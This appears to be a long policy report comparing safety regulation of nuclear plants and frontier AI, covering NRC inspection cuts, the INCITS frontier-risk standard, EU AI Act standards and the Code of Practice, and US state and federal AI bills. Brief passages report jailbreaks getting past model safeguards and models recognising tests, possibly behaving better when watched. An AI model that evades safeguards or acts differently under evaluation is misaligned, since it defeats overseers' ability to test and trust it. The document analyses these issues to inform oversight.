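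The cuts to inspection are more worrying than the faster hearings. In March 2026, the NRC announced a 38% reduction in baseline inspection hours, while keeping at least two resident inspectors at each plant (NRC 2026). A typical two-reactor site would go from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250. King justified the cut by the fall in precursors and unplanned shutdowns, but conceded that these trends cannot show exactly how many hours are enough. The inspections may also have caused some of the improvement. King also recommended spending less time on reviews of boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse.

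The NRC is also phasing out the mock attacks it conducts to test plant security. By 2028 the plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). In July it proposed fixed thresholds to replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard closely resembling the British offshore test. The agency is making these changes with fewer people. GAO's *Nuclear Power* found a net loss of about 500 staff in the two years to June 2026.

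In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress counted 47 regulations under revision and asked whether the NRC had studied their combined effect on safety. They also asked what results would make it restore a requirement it had removed. The NRC will need to base that answer on accident precursors and inspection findings, because at one core accident per century, the accident record would show a mistake far too late.

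## American standards for frontier AI

No American agency licenses frontier AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors, and the government has set no goal for how low their risk of causing a disaster should be. The White House's March 2026 recommendations, quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-Led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026), ask Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new regulator. One standard specifically for the dangers of frontier models is in its early stages.

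### The INCITS project

On 16 June 2026, ANSI invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to help write a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the project as INCITS 594202x, with "202x" as a placeholder for the publication year. The framework is meant to cover every stage of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI's examples of the risks are biological and cybersecurity threats that such systems might help create.

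INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, is a standards body founded in 1961. Its sponsor is the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association that lobbies for companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The arrangement resembles API's in the oil industry, except that ITI sponsors a separate committee and does not issue the standards under its own name. INCITS has to follow ANSI's rules on openness, balance and appeals, but this is only partly reassuring because API also holds ANSI accreditation.

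The INCITS Executive Board is the formal consensus body for more than 40 technical committees, according to ANSI's weekly bulletin, *Standards Action* (2026). Under INCITS's membership rules, anyone with a direct and material interest can apply to join the board. In June it was seeking members in 11 categories, including government, universities and consumers. Three of the categories are for producers (of hardware, software or services, and telecoms or electronics equipment), who could vote together.

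INCITS also has a committee on AI, and its chair, Rohit Israni, spoke for the project in ANSI's announcement. Most of the members on a 2024 list on INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page are companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. The list also includes NIST, the FDA, the National Security Agency and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with catastrophic risk. The committee's officers that year came from Google, Microsoft, Accenture and Israni's firm CertientAI, according to INCITS's *AI* page. Many of the listed companies, such as John Deere and Visa, mainly use AI. They would bear little of the cost of strict rules for frontier developers, so the committee would not necessarily vote for lax rules.

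ANSI did not say who proposed the project. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, clearly has a large part in it. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in the announcement and moderated a panel on it at an ANSI conference in July. The panellists came from NIST, Microsoft and a research centre at Berkeley. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), the agenda for that day, says the framework draws on the risk management processes "published by leading developers", most of whom belong to the Forum.

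ANSI gave no completion date either. The July agenda calls the framework "newly approved", but this presumably means approval to start work, since ANSI was still recruiting people to develop it six weeks earlier. No public draft seems to exist as of late 2026.

### What the existing documents require

Several other documents already guide AI developers. Only one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, is a finished voluntary consensus standard.

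| | Consensus standard? | Limit on risk, or process? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594202x | Yes, if INCITS completes it | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Process | Nobody |
| CAISI guidance | No | Process | Nobody |
| CAISI testing agreements | No | Tests with no public pass mark | Government testers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Process | Private auditors, if the firm wants a certificate |
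| Company frameworks | No | Process, with some thresholds the company can change | Mostly the company |

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out what could go wrong), measure and manage. NIST consulted widely but wrote the text itself. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", but it does say that organisations should stop development safely if catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage them. This is a strong instruction, but each organisation decides when it applies.

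Companies like this flexibility. In a July 2026 keynote, Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI standards division, quoted the equipment maker Schneider Electric's praise for letting firms assess their own risks. That seems sensible for software that schedules factory maintenance, where a mistake mostly hurts the firm itself, but it makes much less sense when most of the victims would be people outside the firm.

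The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that deals most directly with frontier developers. Its staff describe it as the industry's "front door" to government, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus*. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and it revised that guidance in January 2025. The guidance recommends practices such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release, but lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

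CAISI also tests models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to new models before release. NIST (2026) describes such agreements as voluntary and focused on national security. The agreements do not let CAISI block a release, and its published results do not include a pass mark. In September 2025, it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The comparison is useful, but it does not establish whether 8% is low enough.

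The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, since publishing a detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. But outsiders can't judge what a pass means without knowing what the test requires.

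In October the White House and leading AI companies issued a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is also voluntary. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions open. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept the outputs of high-stakes AI systems on "institutional faith".

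ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for any organisation that makes or uses AI. INCITS's AI committee represents the United States on the international committee responsible for it. The standard works like ISO/IEC 27001 in cybersecurity. It lists 38 controls, and an organisation can choose to have an auditor certify it. Anthropic was certified in January 2025, but a company that makes spam filters could get the same certificate, because the standard does not limit what a certified company's models can do or how dangerous they can be.

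### What a limit on risk would need

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes how a company can put a limit on risk into practice. First, the company, or ideally someone outside it, sets a risk tolerance, which is the highest acceptable level of risk. The company then picks risk indicators, such as a model's score on a dangerous task, and control indicators, which measure how well its safeguards work. When a risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicators must reach a matching level.

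Here is how the arithmetic might go, with invented numbers. The tolerance is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack that kills many people. Ten groups a year would seriously attempt one with the model's help, and unrestricted help would raise each group's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. If f is the share of groups that get past the safeguards, the added risk stays within the tolerance when

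10 × 0.002 × f ≤ 0.0001

so f can be at most 0.005, or 1 group in 200. If the next model were three times as helpful to attackers, its safeguards would have to be three times as reliable.

A standard could specify this method today, but nobody can estimate the numbers it needs with much confidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) starts from the traditional tasks of identifying, analysing and mitigating risks, and the science is weakest for analysis.

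Setting the tolerance is more a matter of choice than of science. Earthquake engineers and the NRC each chose a number, but no public body in the United States has done so for AI. The number of serious attempts is harder to determine, because groups that try to kill on this scale are rare and hide what they are doing.

Written tests of a model's contribution are cheap and repeatable, but they may not predict what people can do with the model's help. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on a test of practical virology problems, on which expert virologists averaged 22%. That summer, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The difference was roughly four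 people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Capability tests can also underestimate what a model can do. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly, then succeed after release when someone gives it better instructions or tools. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most such improvements raised benchmark performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Models can often tell when they are being tested, too. Results from Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) imply that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown one transcript from a test and one from real use, would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If a model behaved better when it recognised a test, the results would overstate how well it behaves in real use.

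By the statistical rule of three, a company would need about 600 determined, independent attempts with no successes to be 95% confident that no more than 1 group in 200 would get through its safeguards. Real attempts are not independent, because one person can find a weakness and tell everybody else. Testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking an early version of an Anthropic safeguard and did not find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguard on every kind of question. Anthropic then put a revised version online in February 2025 and invited the public to break it, and someone found a universal jailbreak within a week.

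Speakers at the July conference discussed how capability thresholds and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) can substitute for data that do not yet exist, according to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026). Nuclear engineers do something similar, but they have long test records for a plant's equipment, while AI developers have little comparable data. It is also hard to know whether the standards themselves work. A 2026 report for NIST only sketches a possible way to evaluate whether an AI standard minimises harm and meets its other goals.

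### Company frameworks as raw material

The INCITS committee can build on existing work. The Frontier Model Forum lists 12 companies with published frontier AI frameworks, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum's response to NIST's plans for a standard on testing AI, argues that these frameworks often include much more sophisticated threat modelling than other AI risk management. The argument has merit, because the frameworks typically name specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not.

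The general standards also contain things that the frameworks lack. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two to improve how frontier risks are managed. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, the French nonprofit that developed the method of tolerances and indicators described above, graded 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they organise themselves to do so.

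SaferAI's scores for the companies ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies failed to set a numerical risk tolerance, to say what capabilities would make them pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks. SaferAI graded the companies partly against its own preferred approach, and it graded documents, so a company that does more than it writes down would score too low. Still, other safety-critical industries treat most of the missing practices as basic requirements.

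SaferAI also calculated that a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. A committee that combined the best parts of every framework would therefore still leave out about half of what SaferAI was looking for, and a committee that needs general agreement probably won't get all of those parts.

Companies also revise their frameworks, sometimes weakening them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change publicly.

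Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The revision dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others did. The policy now separates the company's own plans from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. The revision also added regular public risk reports, which improve transparency, and a list of safety goals that the company can adjust.

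Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful company stops while others continue, the less careful ones will set the pace. This worry is reasonable, and it is one of the best arguments for a common standard, because companies might accept rules together that none would accept alone. But a voluntary standard would not assure companies that their rivals will follow it. If an INCITS committee copies Anthropic's framework now, it will also not get the commitment to pause that the framework contained in 2024.

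### Can a committee keep up?

Meserole said that the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". That will be difficult. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. Over t months it therefore grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6). METR's first estimate of the trend, published in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, which gives a useful lower comparison:

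| Time to write the standard | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 times | 3 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | 1,000 times | 35 times |

Public models can now complete tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours. A tenfold increase would raise that to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and a thousandfold increase to roughly 14 years of work. ISO says its standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, and regulators may then need another year or more to recognise or adopt one.

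The last row of the table is not a forecast. The trend might slow down or speed up, and "14 years of work" means little when no one can run the comparison. A model that handles tasks ten times as long is not ten times as likely to help with a biological attack. But even the slower trend is fast enough to make a specific test out of date before a committee can agree on it.

The usual reply is that a standard about process goes out of date much more slowly than a technical limit. Advice to analyse threats before training, test before release and have an outsider check the results still applies when a better model comes out. NIST's framework came out two months before GPT-4, and organisations still use it. According to ANSI, speakers in July considered how to write standards abstractly enough to last.

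Process standards do last, but partly because they leave the hard decisions to the company, as the oil industry's RP 75 did. A risk tolerance can be specific and last just as long. If 1 in 10,000 per year is the right limit for today's models, it is probably about right for next year's too. Only the tests, scores and safeguards used to show whether a model meets that limit need frequent revision.

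A standard could therefore put its risk tolerance and general duties in the main text, and its tests in an annex that changes more often. ASME's code cases work somewhat like this, and the NRC has brought some into force within four months. Four months is still slightly more than one doubling at the pace METR reports, but that is far better than ten doublings.

NIST is trying to speed up the early stage of standards development by writing "zero drafts" that standards bodies can use as a first version. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reports that NIST staff also want more practical evaluations and more involvement from industry. Compliance checks would have to speed up too, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly audits, and a developer may replace its best model several times between audits.

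Updating the annex quickly would require fewer people to agree to each change. That smaller group would decide which tests count and what score is too high, so its make-up could matter more than the balance of the full committee.

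## Europe's AI Act: a law that waited for its standards

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a comprehensive AI law for standards to support. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, leaves much of the technical detail for "high-risk" AI systems to private standards bodies. When their work ran late, the EU postponed the high-risk duties by at least a year. For the most capable general-purpose models, it used a different kind of document, written by independent experts in about nine months.

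### How a harmonised standard works

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the details to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a formal request to the European standards bodies. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations. The standard they write in response is called a harmonised standard. The Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

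Firms can still show compliance in other ways, as with FDA-recognised standards, but they then have to make the case themselves. Applying a standard can also affect who checks compliance. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own compliance. Providers of certain biometric systems need an outside assessor unless they have applied harmonised standards.

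The Commission can refuse to cite a bad standard, and it can restrict or withdraw a citation if a member state or the European Parliament objects. If the standards are late or inadequate, it can write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as cited standards. FERC can send back a grid standard but cannot write its own. In February 2026, however, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning any common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

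Under the Commission's fairly demanding review criteria, tests should be reproducible and requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the Act's rules on quality management, because it rests on a different idea of risk.

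### Three years to the first main standard

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its presentation to national governments, the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives most of the dates up to September 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act, with most high-risk duties due in August 2026 |
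| April 2025 | The first deadline passes without the standards |
| Second quarter of 2025 | A new request moves the deadline to August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming for the last quarter of 2026 |
| July 2026 | They adopt the first main standard, on quality management |

The original deadline would have given firms about 16 months to apply the standards before the duties began. The second deadline fell in the same month the duties began, and the October target fell after that.

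JTC 21 blamed the delays on the novelty and complexity of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked the committee to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well, and to leave comments from that consultation for the next version. This saves time, but a valid objection might not be addressed until firms are already using the standard.

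JTC 21 planned five foundational standards, on trustworthiness, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. A factsheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published standards and 35 under development, but EN 18286 is the only one of the five among the major publications it lists. Several of the other publications on that list are technical reports, and one covers the skills of professional AI ethicists.

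Publication also does not by itself give firms legal protection. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a standard's substance only after CEN and CENELEC have published it, and then decides whether to cite it. EN 18286 mostly governs how a company organises its work, so a firm that follows it would still need other ways to show that its system is accurate enough or secure against attack.

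### How far the missing standards caused the delay

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due. It postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

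The regulation attributes the postponement to late standards, but also to the lack of other guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities to enforce the rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise calls the delay in standardisation "a key factor". The Commission's original proposal is stronger evidence than these statements, because a proposal meant only to give companies more time would not have needed to link the duties to standards. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties would have begun six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives the latest possible start date for the first group as 2 December 2027.

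But in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in 2024 that regulation was holding back European technology firms. The Omnibus also includes changes that have little to do with late standards, such as a weaker duty to train staff about AI and simpler registration. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the reform was mainly a delay, despite the talk of simplification and competitiveness.

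The Act never made its duties depend on finished standards, so the EU could have kept the original date and let firms show compliance in other ways. The Commission could also have started on common specifications when the first deadline passed. Late standards probably explain why these duties moved and roughly how far, while concern about competitiveness better explains why the EU chose to postpone them over the alternatives. The two explanations are hard to separate because the missing standards were also companies' best argument for a pause.

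The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, replaced the link to standards with the fixed dates. If the Commission had confirmed in March 2027 that the standards were ready, its proposal would have started the duties for hiring software in September, three months earlier than they will now begin. But the fixed dates give companies on the standards committee more reason to finish the standards, because under the proposal they could have put off their own legal duties by working slowly, at least until the latest possible date.

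The postponement will also allow more systems to stay outside the rules after 2027. If a company sells even one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly.

### Who sits on JTC 21

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that over 1,000 experts contribute to JTC 21's work, in five working groups and the national standards bodies. Estimates of industry's share differ. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 committee members it had identified came from companies or consultancies. Two months later, a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

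Both figures could be correct. They may cover different people, and a self-employed consultant with technology clients could count as a consultant in one count and an independent in the other. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. Even the Commission says it has no official statistics on members by sector.

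Some groups outside big business have real influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, has experts in every working group, and the trade unions' confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The EU gives these three bodies and an environmental coalition a total of about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover their standards work in every field. *Regulating AI Agents* found that academics and civil society take little part, often because they lack resources or don't know they can.

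The Commission responds that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument when the committee is deciding how to test a system's accuracy, but a much weaker one when it has to decide, for example, how much more often a hiring tool may wrongly reject women than men, because the people affected are not the companies applying the standard.

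Corporate Europe Observatory also asked who was accountable for the result. The European Commission (2025) replied that it was "not responsible for the content they produce", though it could decide whether to endorse the standards. The group complained to the Ombudsman, who cited a 2016 ruling by the EU's highest court that the Commission must monitor such work in detail. The Commission then acknowledged "several key responsibilities" and said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In November 2026 the Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

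### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

Most high-risk systems could harm people one at a time and fairly often, for example by wrongly refusing them a loan. The Act addresses rarer, more severe dangers mainly through its rules on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

The Act called for a Code of Practice to spell out these duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the largest models, appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts published three drafts, took comments on each, and released the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. Model developers had separate workshops with the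 experts, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

The Code's chapter on safety and security covers four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over a model

A developer that signs it must write a safety framework, test its models for these risks, protect the models from theft and send the AI Office a report before release. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. It must report serious incidents, within two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure and within ten for a death.

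The developer must also define in advance the level of risk it will accept, and not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. This restores something like the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from its own policy. But the Code sets no common limit, so each developer chooses its own, which the AI Office can challenge.

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code went beyond the Act, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

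The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes or a recall, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them.

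### Nine months against three years

The experts finished the Code in just over nine months, while the first main standard took 38 months from the Commission's request, partly because the standards bodies started before the Act was final. Counting from the Act's publication, the first standard took two years, about two and a half times as long as the Code, and most of the main standards were still to come.

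The gap is more likely due to who made the decisions than to how many people took part, since each process attracted about 1,000. The Code's experts could read the comments and then decide themselves, whereas JTC 21 had to find general agreement and then put its drafts through national standards bodies. The experts could also build on the safety frameworks that leading developers had already published.

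But the Code was easier to finish than the standards. Its safety chapter applies to a small number of very large developers and mostly tells them what to assess and report. The standards have to work for thousands of firms making products as different as exam-grading software and medical scanners, and the Commission wants tests that give the same result whoever runs them. The Code also has less legal force. The Omnibus states that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity, although developers may rely on an approved one to show that they comply.

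The comparison shows that a public body can get rules on severe AI risks written in under a year if it appoints the authors and does not wait for consensus. Even that is about two and a half doublings at the pace METR reports. The comparison does not establish that JTC 21 would have needed three years to write something like the Code, or that independent experts could have written all the high-risk standards in nine months.

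Harmonised standards could eventually cover general-purpose models too. The Act lets developers rely on the Code until such a standard exists. Following the standard would then give them a presumption of conformity, which following the Code does not. The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, so the Code will probably remain the main guide for some years.

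## How American laws and bills would use AI standards

In Europe, a firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. American AI laws mostly give standards less force. Texas accepts them as part of a legal defence, while California and New York only require developers to explain how they use them. The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would rely on private standards even less. The government would write the minimum rules itself, and government-licensed private assessors would judge whether the largest developers' safety measures are good enough.

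### What the states do with standards

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets the attorney general seek up to $200,000 for a violation. A company can escape liability if it discovered the problem through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised framework. NIST's framework sets no limit on risk, so it is a weak basis for a defence. That weakness matters little for catastrophic risk, because the Act mostly bans deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm.

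Bills in other states would go further. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would shield developers from product liability suits if they follow industry practice on testing and send the state a data sheet. A Washington State bill is close to the European model, because it would presume that firms comply with its requirements if they follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado's AI Act was the first to require companies that use AI to follow such a framework, but a state working group then proposed removing the references to outside standards.

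Following a standard also doesn't always protect a company in court. Judges usually treat compliance as a sign of good faith when they consider punitive damages, but Fryc lists exceptions, including manufacturers that met industry standards while resisting safer designs to save money.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, their written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how far the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could apparently comply by stating that it uses very few. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a similar duty.

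Disclosure still has some value. Outsiders can compare the published frameworks, as SaferAI did, and a developer that breaks its own rules can face a fine. If INCITS finishes its frontier AI standard, developers in both states will probably have to say what they do with it, which would put some pressure on them to follow it.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that Illinois has no system for licensing the auditors. Virginia considered a licensing system, but the law it passed this year only orders a study.

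AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act starts from the same duties:

| | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside check | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
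| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None required | $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | 72 hours | Yearly audit, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model | Not law |

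A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that California's framework requirement covers, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Fines that grow every day are a better deterrent, though a very large company could still afford them for some time.

### Executive Order 14409 and federal testing

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 does not rely on private standards. It sets up a voluntary arrangement in which certain developers share models with the government before release, so that officials can assess the risks to national security and cybersecurity. The order imposes no fine on developers that decline to take part.

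The arrangement may have become less voluntary since then. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The government buys from these companies and controls their chip exports, so it has many ways to pressure them without a statute. But developers have no published standard to meet and no clear right of appeal, and the next administration could drop the arrangement.

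### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that covered topics from AI fraud to job losses. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would have given CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, $100 million a year for three years. It would also have had CAISI develop voluntary standards for AI security and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that judge a developer's safety measures.

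The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The sponsors then made the frontier part a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far.

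The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) depend on a developer's size. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the time of release, and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework. An outside auditor checks every year whether it has done so.
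- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed IVO.

Each year, an auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, as a certifier would under ISO/IEC 42001. The IVO also judges whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate, a judgment that a management-system standard leaves to the company.

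A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and write rules for licensing IVOs. The official would have to review the framework requirements at least once a year, whereas OMB expects agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years. The 180-day deadline is optimistic for a new office that would also have to publish drafts and consider comments. The Pentagon took almost six years to put its cybersecurity certification scheme into contracts.

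No clause requires or recognises a consensus standard. A developer must describe how it incorporates "widely-accepted" approaches, best practices, frameworks and methods, and the Under Secretary must consider these when setting minimum requirements for IVO assessments. But the 1995 law that makes agencies prefer consensus standards would apply to the Under Secretary, so a finished INCITS standard could enter the federal rules. The Under Secretary could also reject the standard as inadequate, with an explanation to OMB.

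### How the licensed assessors would work

Before these bills, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed licensing private regulators for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would set the outcomes they want, private regulators would compete to find efficient ways to achieve them, and each company would have to buy a regulator's services. The hope is that private regulators can hire better experts and change their methods faster than an agency can.

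The FRONTIER Act follows this plan fairly closely. An applicant for an IVO licence must explain which tests and measurements it will use and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The duty to hire an IVO begins about a year after the first one with spare capacity gets its licence.

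The IVO sees unredacted records and reports to the government and the developer simultaneously at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to answer its recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the answer is adequate. If something important changes between reports, such as a model showing an unexpected ability, the IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that its earlier findings no longer hold. Supplemental reports matter because, at METR's estimated pace, the length of task that models can complete more than triples in six months.

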